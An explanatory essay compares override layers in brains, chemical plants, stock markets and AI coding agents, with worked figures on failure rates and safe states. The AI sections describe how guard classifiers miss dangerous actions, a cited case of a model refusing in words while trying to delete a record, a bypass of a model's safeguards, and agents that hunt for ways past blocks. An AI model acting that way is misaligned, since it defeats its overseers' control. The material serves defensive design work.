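# Override mechanisms in brains, industrial plants, markets and AI systems

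## What an override layer is, and four examples

An override layer monitors another system as it acts and can stop it. The system that normally decides and acts is the primary controller, such as the motor cortex in a brain, the control system of a chemical plant, the traders on a stock exchange, or an AI model working on someone's code. The override layer has only a few possible responses, often just one, which is to halt the action or replace it with a milder one. It does not do the controller's job.

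Giossi, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the external globus pallidus and information flow in cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuits*, begin with a familiar case. A pedestrian waits at a crossing, gets the green signal and steps off the kerb. Something approaches fast from the side. The pedestrian steps back before knowing why, and a car runs the red light. Given the signal, nothing was wrong with the decision to cross; a faster process cancelled it on fresh evidence. (Waiting for the green signal is another matter. There the pedestrian simply chose not to walk yet, and no override had to act.)

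The car is a demand, meaning an occasion when the override should act. If the pedestrian keeps walking or stops too late, that is a missed stop. If the pedestrian jumps back from a passing shadow, that is a false stop. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of the car and the collision, and the override has to do everything within it.

An override layer has five parts: sensing, decision, actuation, a safe state and a reset. A storage tank, the typical example in Vaudrey and de Salis's *Functional Safety* (2017), shows all five. As a pump fills the tank, a sensor measures the level (sensing) and a rule compares the reading with a preset limit (decision). At the limit, the pump stops and a series of valves close (actuation). The safe state is the condition into which a stop puts the system, here a full tank with nothing coming in. To reset the system, somebody has to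 draw the level down and start the pump again. The reset is easy to leave vague. A sample specification in Goteti's *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (2020) gives the trip pressure to a hundredth of a bar but leaves "How to Reset after trip ?" as a question for the engineer to answer.

### The stop pathway in the brain

The basal ganglia are a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain that form loops with the cortex and help to select movements. In the classical account, which Giossi and colleagues set out before criticising it, the basal ganglia inhibit movement by default. Their output nucleus, the internal globus pallidus, fires all the time and inhibits the thalamus, which would otherwise excite the cortex and help a movement to start. A "go" signal lifts this inhibition through the direct pathway. The cortex excites neurons in the striatum, the main input nucleus, and those neurons inhibit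 the internal pallidus, which frees the thalamus and makes the movement more likely. The indirect pathway, which runs from the striatum through the external globus pallidus, makes the movement less likely. The two pathways compete while a person is choosing whether to move.

Urgent stops take a shortcut called the hyperdirect pathway. The frontal cortex bypasses the striatum and excites the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that in turn excites the internal pallidus. Only two synapses separate the cortex from this output, and the signal puts the brake back on. Psychologists model stopping as a race between the go and stop signals. If the brake comes on soon enough, the movement never happens; otherwise it goes ahead. The stop seems to be unselective. Aron, Herz and colleagues (2016) argue in *Frontosubthalamic Circuits for Control of Action and Cognition* that a major function of the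 subthalamic nucleus is to pause behaviour and thought broadly, in response to stop signals, conflict between options or surprise.

Researchers study this with the stop-signal task. A participant presses a button on seeing a cue, such as a green circle, but on some trials a tone follows within a few hundred milliseconds and the participant must hold back. Experimenters vary the delay before the tone to estimate the stop-signal reaction time, which is the time a person needs to cancel a movement after the signal. They can't measure it directly because when a person stops successfully, there is no button press to time.

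Giossi and colleagues question the model of three separate routes. They point out that it rests on inference from the wiring as anatomists then understood it, and on correlations between stop signals and fast activity in the subthalamic nucleus. It also assumes that information flows only downwards and that the routes do not meet before the output. But about a fifth of the neurons in the external pallidus send their axons back up to the striatum, where the go signal starts. If Giossi and colleagues are right about what those neurons do, the brain's override and its primary controller share more circuitry than the textbook diagram shows.

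### The safety instrumented system

A chemical plant has control loops that hold pressure, temperature and level near their set points. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. The international standard IEC 61511 covers these systems from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. Goteti, a safety engineer at Honeywell, says that to count as independent, a protection layer should not rely on the other layers, and should differ from them in kind, be physically separate from them, and share few causes of failure with them.

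His worked example is a pressure vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5. An alarm alerts the operator at 3.5 bar, the safety instrumented system closes a shutdown valve just above 3.75, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4. The shutdown valve needs power to stay open, so a loss of power closes it. If the pressure transmitter fails, a repair timer starts, and the valve closes when the time runs out. With both design choices, a fault in the override causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than a missed one.

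The reason for adding the trip is a short calculation. Suppose the ordinary control loop fails once in ten years, and the relief valve and the trip each fail on one demand in a hundred. That last figure is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that an override fails when somebody needs it. If escaping gas always ignites, the expected frequency of an explosion is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00001 per year,

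or one in 100,000 years, which is the target in the example for an accident that kills one person. Without the trip the answer is one in 1,000 years. The alarm at 3.5 bar earns no credit in this sum, and rightly, because it runs in the same control loop whose failure starts the accident. The multiplication also holds only if the trip and the relief valve fail independently of each other. Most plant trips are humbler than this one. Vaudrey and de Salis note that an ordinary trip will do where the necessary risk reduction is less than tenfold; above that, the standard requires a rated level of reliability.

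### The market-wide circuit breaker

On October 19, 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. According to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998), record volume crippled the New York Stock Exchange's order-routing system, the Federal Reserve's payment network suffered delays and halts, and banks could not tell whether the clearinghouses were solvent. The market was already stopping piecemeal, and at one point two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in stock-index products because more than a fifth of the underlying stocks were not trading. A working group of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators concluded that planned halts, coordinated across all exchanges, would do less damage than unplanned ones, and that they should be rare. In October 1988 the New York exchange adopted a one-hour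 halt after a 250-point fall and a two-hour halt after a 400-point fall, which were drops of about 12 and 20 percent at the time.

As the index rose, limits set in points represented smaller percentage falls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts what followed. The exchanges had raised the limits to 350 and 550 points by October 27, 1997, when a fall of just 4.5 percent triggered the first halt. After trading resumed, prices fell again and reached the second limit at 7 percent. In 1998 the regulators switched to limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, prices dropped about 9 percent and rebounded without triggering a market-wide halt. According to Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that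 a halt would have been better.

The present limits, which date from 2012, are 7, 13 and 20 percent below the previous day's close of the S&P 500, a broader index. According to the official investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent at any time ends the trading day. During a halt, exchanges keep accepting orders but do not match them. The reset is an auction that matches the waiting orders at one price. A gentler mechanism for single stocks restricts trades to a moving price band. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

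The 7 percent limit tripped on four days in March 2020. The New York exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that they had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive". A wider limit can still trip often. South Korea's first limit is 8 percent, followed by 15 and 20, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the halt of November 6, 2026 was the country's tenth of the year.

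### The guard model

A guard model is a classifier that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Early guard models checked text. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is a language model that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe against a list of hazard categories. The potential harm is greater with an agent because it runs commands itself and can permanently delete a database, while a harmful reply still needs a reader to act on it.

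Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, hands the approvals to a classifier. Tools that only read files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and operations outside the folder go to the classifier, which runs a quick check first and a slower one only if the first raises a flag.

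The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot get a bad action approved. It also removes tool outputs, because hostile instructions tend to enter there. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, a person takes over the decision. If the agent is running with no person to ask, the process terminates.

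Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command in an ordinary approval request. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in a mock environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so the gap may be narrower among engineers protecting their own systems. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

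### The four side by side

| System | What it monitors | What decides | Typical speed | What a stop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop pathway | Signals of danger, conflict or surprise | Frontal cortex, acting through the subthalamic nucleus | A fraction of a second | Suppresses movement broadly |
| Safety instrumented system | Pressure, temperature, level or flow | Fixed logic with a preset limit | Depends on the hazard; often seconds | Closes valves or cuts power, and holds until reset |
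| Market-wide circuit breaker | Fall in a share index since the previous close | A published rule | Index updated every second | Halts trading for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day |
| Guard model for an agent | Each proposed action, with the user's instructions | A trained classifier | A short delay before the action runs | Blocks one action; the agent tries another way |

The plant trip and the circuit breaker in the table act when a measurement crosses a threshold, after something has begun to go wrong. A guard model has to judge a proposed action before it takes effect, and there may be nothing to measure. For example, deleting a branch of code is routine if the user asked for it and destructive if not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but mistook an earlier remark by the user for permission.

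Three problems recur across these systems. The first is latency. On March 9, 2020, the American trading halt came 4 minutes and 13 seconds after the market opened, although by Connault's estimate the fair value of the index was past the limit from the first second. The second is false stops. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* records that erroneous trades had triggered an earlier kind of single-stock breaker. The third is bypass, in which people disable or avoid the override, with or without permission. Vaudrey and de Salis mention explosion suppressors that plants disabled because they kept going off for no reason.

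### A running example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that takes 10,000 checked actions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and the figures in a real deployment could differ widely.

In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, the full classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the guard model in the example had these error rates, it would wrongly stop about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions each day. Of the 10 dangerous actions, it would stop 8.3 on average and miss 1.7. About five out of six of the roughly 48 daily stops would therefore be false, despite the low false-stop rate, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

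The miss rate is much the less certain of the two. It is based on nine misses in 52 cases, or 17 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, or roughly one to three missed stops a day. Anthropic's later tests produced lower rates, 11 percent in the study with paid testers and 7 percent on a set of synthetic attacks, but they used different material. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, and the synthetic attacks came from an outside firm whose earlier findings Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier.

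Process engineers would read 0.17 as a probability of failure on demand. A classifier with that failure rate cuts dangerous actions by a factor of about six. That is short of the tenfold reduction at which a plant trip starts to need a reliability rating, and far from the hundredfold reduction in Goteti's pressure vessel. The comparison is rough, since a trip mostly fails when a part breaks and a classifier mostly fails by misjudging a case. Either way, 1.7 dangerous actions a day get through at the company in the example, or about fifty a month.

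## Choosing what to stop, the safe state and the way back

The running example counts ten dangerous actions a day without defining "dangerous", so a process engineer could not start a design from it. In chemical plants, the first step is to write two sentences, one stating the event to prevent and the other stating an action and the sign that should trigger it. *Guidelines for the application of IEC 61511-1* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003) gives an example of each. The event is the pressure in a certain vessel exceeding 100 bar, and the action is to close a certain valve within five seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar.

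Taken literally, the pair fails because the pressure can keep rising during the five seconds. A later clause in the same guidance corrects this by requiring the limit to lie above the normal operating range and below the harmful value, with an allowance for response time and measurement error. If the pressure can climb by 2 bar a second and the sensor may read 1 bar low, the limit for a five-second valve must be no higher than 100 − (5 × 2) − 1 = 89 bar.

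The sign also has to suit the event. The guidance warns against backing up a pressure sensor with a level sensor, because the vessel may exceed its pressure limit before the level looks high. People can also misinterpret a correct reading. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law handles stops in different industries, describes a toxic release that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014. Alarms reported high pressure that night. The staff blamed water collecting in the vent pipes, a familiar nuisance, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan.

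Market regulators want to prevent disorderly trading, in which sellers can't find buyers at any sensible price. They use a 7 percent fall in an index as a precise sign of this vaguely defined event. But an index can also fall that far in orderly trading on terrible news.

With a coding agent, even a measurable stand-in for the harmful event is hard to find. The event might be "loss of production data that the user did not want to lose", and no sensor measures what a user wants. What the agent writes is also a poor guide to what it will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven language models, all of them old by now, on four tasks with a set of file tools. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the model refused in writing and called the request unethical and illegal, so an override that checked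 only its prose would have recorded a refusal. The model then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record.

Another failure in the same study was much easier to detect. Asked for an average profit, the agent calculated it correctly, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. A short program could catch this by flagging three identical tool calls in a row. Much of the hazard in the running example can also be checked with simple rules, such as how many rows a command deletes, whether it touches the production database, and how much money it spends. Fixed limits can cover those, leaving the classifier to interpret the rest, which is mostly whether the user asked for the action.

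### Kinds of stop

Once the sign appears, the override has to put the system into a safe state. The options differ in how much of the work they preserve and how they fail.

| Kind of stop | Example | What it preserves | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the energy | A shutdown valve that closes when power is lost | Very little; the process has to start again | The energy was holding a hazard in check |
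| Hold everything still | A trading halt | Positions and work in progress | The danger grows during the wait |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Backup control laws in an aircraft | Basic operation | The handover comes too late for the simpler controller to cope |
| Refuse one action | A guard model blocking a command | All the other work | The refused action would have finished or repaired something |
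| Pass the decision to a person | An agent asking its user | The chance to go ahead | Nobody answers, or someone approves without reading |

Machine designers already classify stops by what happens to the power. Under IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, a category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Escalators also need more than one kind of stop. For ordinary halts, Perez describes a "glide stop" that slows the steps over about a metre and a half so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency stop acts immediately and can injure people.

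To choose between them, a designer can ask what will happen if the controller does nothing. The pedestrian in the opening example stepped back from the car because freezing would have left them in the road. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, because stopping in a tunnel during a fire would be dangerous.

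That last design depends on passengers knowing that the alarm has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

### Handing over while there is still time: the Simplex architecture

Handing over is the most demanding of these options, and control engineers have worked out when it is safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system combines a complex controller that performs well but has not been proved correct with a less capable one that is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state from which the simple one can't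 recover. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose flight software included a controller tuned for the new aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

A state is recoverable if the verified controller can bring the system from it to safety without crossing a limit. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable.

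Take a warehouse cart heading for a wall at 4 metres a second. The verified controller just brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 16 / 4 = 4 metres.

Switching at 4 metres would be too late, because the cart can speed up between checks. Suppose the monitor checks twice a second and the complex controller could accelerate the cart at 2 metres per second squared between checks. In that half-second the cart could travel 2.25 metres and reach 5 metres a second, and braking from that speed takes another 6.25 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch if the cart is within 8.5 metres of the wall at any check. That is more than twice the original 4-metre braking distance, and a slower monitor or weaker brakes would increase it further.

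For systems with many variables, Sha defined the boundary of R with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and always decreases under the verified controller. If the vector x measures how far the system is from its target, the boundary can be an ellipsoid, xᵀPx = 1, where the matrix P comes from the system's dynamics under that controller. From any point inside the ellipsoid, the verified controller can bring the system back to its target without the system leaving the ellipsoid.

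None of this requires understanding the complex controller, which could be a language model. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, apply a related idea to chemical plants. When something breaks, a language model proposes a way to bring the plant to a safe operating mode without a full shutdown, but it cannot carry out the plan itself. A separate validator checks that the valves and pumps in the plan exist and that the plant can move between the proposed states, or it runs the plan in a simulation. The simulation matters because a temperature target can be a valid number but unreachable if the cooling is already at its maximum. If the validator rejects a plan, the model gets the reason and tries again. If it uses up its allowed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

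The companion study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), tested the method only in simulation, on a mixing unit and a reactor. Two small models found valid recovery plans in the time available. The tutorial rules out the method for processes that need a reaction within milliseconds.

Simplex is harder to apply to a coding agent because there is no simple, verified programmer to hand over to. Handing over to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does with some requests, limits capability but verifies nothing. Yu and colleagues call the adaptation an open question. They propose a supervision layer that compares what an agent has declared with what it does, and they report that it caught the violations they had recorded without stopping any harmless work. But they tested it by replaying those same recordings, and only one of their four tasks was harmless, so the test is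 weak evidence that the layer leaves harmless work alone.

A coding agent's closest equivalent to a verified controller is probably a restore script, which returns files and databases to a saved snapshot. R is then the set of states that the script can undo. An edited file and a deleted table with a recent backup are inside R, but an email to a customer or a leaked password is outside it as soon as it happens. On this view, the override can be lenient with reversible actions but must act before irreversible ones.

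### When the stop does the damage

A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Cutting the power without accounting for this can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. The IEC guidance therefore calls for the safe state to be specified in full: which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, what each pump and compressor does, and in what order. "Shut off the steam" is usually too vague, because one heater may only need the flow brought below 10 percent of normal within a minute, while another may need a tight seal within seconds. The guidance also advises engineers to keep actions that are merely convenient, such as those that speed up the next start, out of the safety function, because each extra part makes it harder to show that the whole is reliable.

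Restarting a plant is also hazardous. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, the operators had overfilled a distillation tower. An unnecessary shutdown therefore not only interrupts production but also exposes the plant to the risks of another restart.

A system can also stop and then fail to stay stopped. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. In Perez's account, he set too few hand brakes to hold it, and air brakes, which depended on a running locomotive, made up the difference. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled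 down into the town, and 47 people died. Shutting down the engine was the standard response to a fire, but the parked train was safe only while the engine ran. By contrast, a plant valve designed to close when it loses power moves to its safe position when the power is cut.

A trading halt leaves people holding positions they may urgently need to close. Suppose a trader has bought shares with borrowed money, and the lender wants more cash by the afternoon. The trader can't sell the shares during the halt, so they may be forced to sell something else in a market that is still open. A firm that has sold options has a similar problem, because it needs to trade the shares to keep its risk steady. The harm is limited if traders know the halt will last only 15 minutes, but a halt for the rest of the day leaves everybody exposed to the overnight news.

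For an AI agent, the standard example of a task that is hard to stop safely is a database migration. Suppose the agent is splitting customers' full names into two columns. It adds the new columns, copies the data across, switches the application over to them and deletes the old column. If the override stops it during the copying, nothing breaks, because the application still reads the old column. If the override stops it during the switch, some servers may be writing to the old column and others to the new ones, and the records become inconsistent. An agent that restructured the old column in place would have no good stopping point until it finished. Safety depends largely on the order of the steps, so someone has to settle that order before the agent begins.

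Blocking a single action can do the same kind of harm. If an agent has taken a website offline to update it and the guard model blocks the command that would bring it back, the site stays down. Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it scheduled and instructions it sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. Many deployed agents have no way to undo what they have done.

### The way back

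After a plant trip, the pressure usually falls below the limit because the trip worked. If the system then restarted itself, it could run back into the same fault. Plant trips therefore latch, which means they hold the safe state until somebody releases it. According to the IEC guidance, the operator should normally have to take a manual action before the system can restart. Some plants use an electronic reset switch for this, and others use a latching handle on the valve's own control, which someone has to go out to the equipment to reset.

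Exchanges reset by the clock, but they don't simply switch trading back on. They hold an auction. Suppose these orders for a share have built up during a halt:

- Buyers want 300 shares at up to $102, 200 at up to $100 and 400 at up to $98.
- Sellers offer 250 shares at $97 or more, 200 at $99 or more and 300 at $101 or more.

At $98, buyers want 900 shares but sellers offer only 250, so 250 can trade. At $101, buyers want 300 and sellers offer 750, so 300 can trade. At any price from $99 to $100, buyers want 500 and sellers offer 450, so 450 can trade, the most at any price. The exchange uses a tie-breaking rule to pick one price in that range and fills all the matched orders at that price. The auction gathers scattered demand in one place, so the first trade after the halt doesn't depend on who is quickest.

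A reopening auction works less well when few people have sent orders. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 US stocks and exchange-traded funds on August 24, 2015, and some of these securities paused again after reopening. Exchanges now extend a single-stock pause if the auction price would fall outside a set range, and they widen the range with each extension. No pause or auction can guarantee that the selling is over, as the second halt of October 1997 showed.

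In aviation, a grounding ends when there is evidence that the problem has been fixed. The 737 MAX grounding had no end date. The regulator lifted it in November 2020 with an order listing the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. In a similar case in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the AI model Claude Fable 5 because of a known way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. By Perez's account, Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after training a classifier that blocked the method.

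An agent's task needs some of all three. A timer alone is a poor reset, since an agent that resumes with the same plan will propose the same action. The agent's information may also be out of date, because a colleague may have changed the files or a temporary permission may have expired. Before resuming, the agent should check the current state and treat earlier approvals as expired.

### What current rules require

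Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a stop. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

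The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these categories. Where Article 14 does apply, the designer still has to answer most of the questions in this section, because the article doesn't define a safe state. Perez points out that it also doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered what to preserve during a stop or when to resume.

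Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) covers the company's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

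That makes "task failed" an acceptable outcome, which is useful because an agent that treats every block as an obstacle will keep looking for a way past it. But the rule applies to the primary controller, so a company would still need an override for when the model doesn't follow it. Failing can also be unsafe. For example, an agent that abandons the migration during the switch between columns leaves the records inconsistent.

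### A safe state for the coding agent

In the running example, the override is meant to prevent lasting loss or exposure of data, or loss of a live service, without the user's authorisation. For most of the 10,000 daily actions, the best response to a demand is to refuse that one action, leave everything else as it is and let the agent continue, because about 40 of the guard model's 48 daily stops are false. If each stop latched until a person had spent five minutes on it, resets would take four hours a day, and about 3 hours 20 minutes of that would go on harmless actions.

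Linked actions need different treatment. Suppose that 20 times a day the agent runs an operation of ten steps that belong together, such as a migration. At the guard's false-stop rate of 0.4 percent, and if its errors are independent, the chance that a false stop lands somewhere in a given operation is

1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 3.9 percent,

or about 0.8 operations a day, most of them with work half done. The company could instead have the guard judge the whole plan before the first step, and after that use a simple program to confirm that each step matches the approved plan. At the same error rate, false stops would drop to 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 a day, about one every 12 days, and each would come before the agent had changed anything. The rate might well be worse for plans, which are harder to judge than single commands. If a step departs from the plan, the safe state is the last snapshot, so the agent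 has to take one before it starts.

If a dangerous action gets through, the company should halt the agent completely. It should revoke the agent's credentials, which works whatever the model writes next, then cancel its scheduled jobs and keep the logs. The halt should latch until a person has found the cause and releases it. At the guard's 17 percent miss rate, at least one dangerous action gets through on about five days in six, so if the company noticed every miss, it would halt the agent on most days.

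## Separating the override from the controller

Revoking an agent's credentials reliably stops it because this happens on a system the agent doesn't control. Most overrides are less separate from the controller they monitor. They share a sensor, computer, valve or network with it, and a fault in the shared part can disable both.

The storage tank from the first section shows where this can happen. If the trip reads the same float as the filling controls and that float sticks at half full, the pump keeps running and the trip never activates. If the trip has its own float but runs as a few extra lines of code on the control computer, a freeze with the pump on disables the trip too. If the trip has its own float and computer but closes the same inlet valve that the controls use, the tank still overflows when that valve has jammed open. A designer therefore has to ask separately what the override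 reads, how it decides and how it acts.

### Separation in plants and markets

IEC 61511, the safety standard for industrial process plants, requires the normal control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system. An owner is exempt from this requirement only if the control system is also built and maintained to the safety standard, and engineers would then need a formal review each time they retuned a control loop.

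Under the standard, one sensor or valve also should not serve both systems if its failure would cause a demand and disable the response to it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is still acceptable. The jammed inlet valve is an example of such a failure.

The guidance to the standard distinguishes identical separation, where the two separate systems use the same technology, from diverse separation, where they use different ones. Two identical controllers protect against a part wearing out in one of them, but not against a design fault, because both have it.

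The standard still allows information to pass between the two systems, as long as this can't impair the safety function. Operators want the trip's readings on their usual screens, and comparing two sensors is a good way to find a faulty one. But the operators' screens must not be able to change the safety program.

In 2017, hackers attacked that program at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which investigators named Triton, targeted one make of safety controller. According to the security company FireEye, the hackers gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the controllers and reprogrammed them from there. Some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down, which prompted the investigation. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position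 that allows changes.

The safety controllers were separate machines with their own logic, but that did not help much once an outsider could rewrite the logic over a network. The means of changing an override therefore needs to be separate too, and a key that somebody has to turn by hand separates it better than a password on a connected computer.

Trading halts are only partly separate from the market they interrupt. The rule is public and fixed in advance, so no trader can argue with it, and the exchange enforces it by ceasing to match orders. But the index that triggers a halt is calculated from the same trading that the halt is meant to interrupt. Just after the market opens, the index still uses the previous day's prices for stocks that have not yet traded, so it is slow to reflect an overnight crash.

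### A private line to a shared output

In the brain, the eyes and ears that guide a movement also pick up the signal to cancel it, so any separation between the override and the controller has to come later in processing. The main candidate is the hyperdirect pathway, the shortcut from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus.

Chen, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2020), in *Prefrontal-Subthalamic Hyperdirect Pathway Modulates Movement Inhibition in Humans*, looked for this pathway during surgery. Surgeons treat some people with Parkinson's disease by implanting a stimulating electrode deep in the brain, and the patients are awake for part of the operation. The 21 patients in the study also agreed to have a temporary strip of electrodes placed on the frontal cortex. The researchers sent small pulses into the subthalamic nucleus and recorded a response in the inferior frontal gyrus, at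 the side of the frontal lobe, an average of 2.2 milliseconds later.

Such a pulse travels backwards along a nerve fibre, from its far end to the cell the fibre grows from. The distance is about 5 centimetres, so the speed is about 25 metres a second. The pulse arrives too quickly to have crossed from one neuron to another, so a single fibre must run from the frontal cortex to the nucleus.

It is less certain that this fibre does the stopping. In ten of the patients, who gave usable results on a stop-signal task, activity in the cortex came before activity in the nucleus, and the patients whose two signals matched most closely stopped fastest. But within a single patient, the match was no closer on successful stops than on failed ones.

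However, *Multi-study fMRI outlooks on subcortical BOLD responses in the stop-signal paradigm* (Isherwood, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) pooled the raw data from five brain imaging studies and found little evidence that people use the hyperdirect pathway when they stop successfully. Activity in the subthalamic nucleus rose clearly above its level in ordinary go trials only when people failed to stop. But fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, and the nucleus is tiny, so it could miss a brief signal. An April 2026 review, *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder), describes the contribution of each stopping pathway as still debated.

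The decision to stop may also depend on the decision to move. *Competing basal ganglia pathways* compares models of how people perform when they have to cancel a movement. A model in which the stop process starts from the point the go process has reached fits the data much better than models in which the two run independently.

*Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* describes how the brain's go pathway and both stopping pathways converge on the internal globus pallidus. The equivalent in an industrial plant would be a controller and a trip that operate the same valve.

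In *A causal role for the human subthalamic nucleus in non-selective cortico-motor inhibition*, Wessel, Diesburg and colleagues (2022) disrupted the subthalamic nucleus to test what it contributes. They studied 20 Parkinson's patients who already had stimulators in the nucleus and 20 healthy people of similar age. Participants did a spoken version of the stop-signal task while one hand rested on a table. Magnetic pulses over the motor cortex made a muscle in that hand twitch, and the size of the twitch showed how ready the motor system was to move the hand.

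With the stimulators off, the twitches were smaller when patients stopped speaking than when they went ahead and spoke. The difference appeared between 170 and 260 milliseconds after the stop signal, and the healthy participants showed it too. The task didn't involve the hand, so the brain was suppressing movement much more broadly than it needed to. The difference disappeared with the stimulators on.

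Yet the patients stopped speaking about as fast either way. Their average stop-signal reaction time was 351 milliseconds with stimulation and 356 without. Wessel and colleagues suggest that broad suppression is only the first of several steps, and they doubt that one reaction time can capture them all. Or stopping may not need the broad suppression. The direct comparison between the two sessions was also fragile, since it barely reached significance (p = 0.047), and only at 230 milliseconds.

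A shared output also makes it hard to adjust the override without affecting the controller. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026), 19 patients pressed a button for one symbol and held still for another. Stimulation made them respond faster, which is partly what the treatment is for, but it also made them press more often when they should have held still. Both effects correlated with stimulation of fibres from a different frontal region, the supplementary motor complex. The correlation comes from 15 patients and relies on a wiring map built from other people's scans.

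### What the guard model reads

Claude Code's auto mode keeps its classifier separate from the agent partly by never showing the classifier the agent's explanations or the results of the agent's commands.

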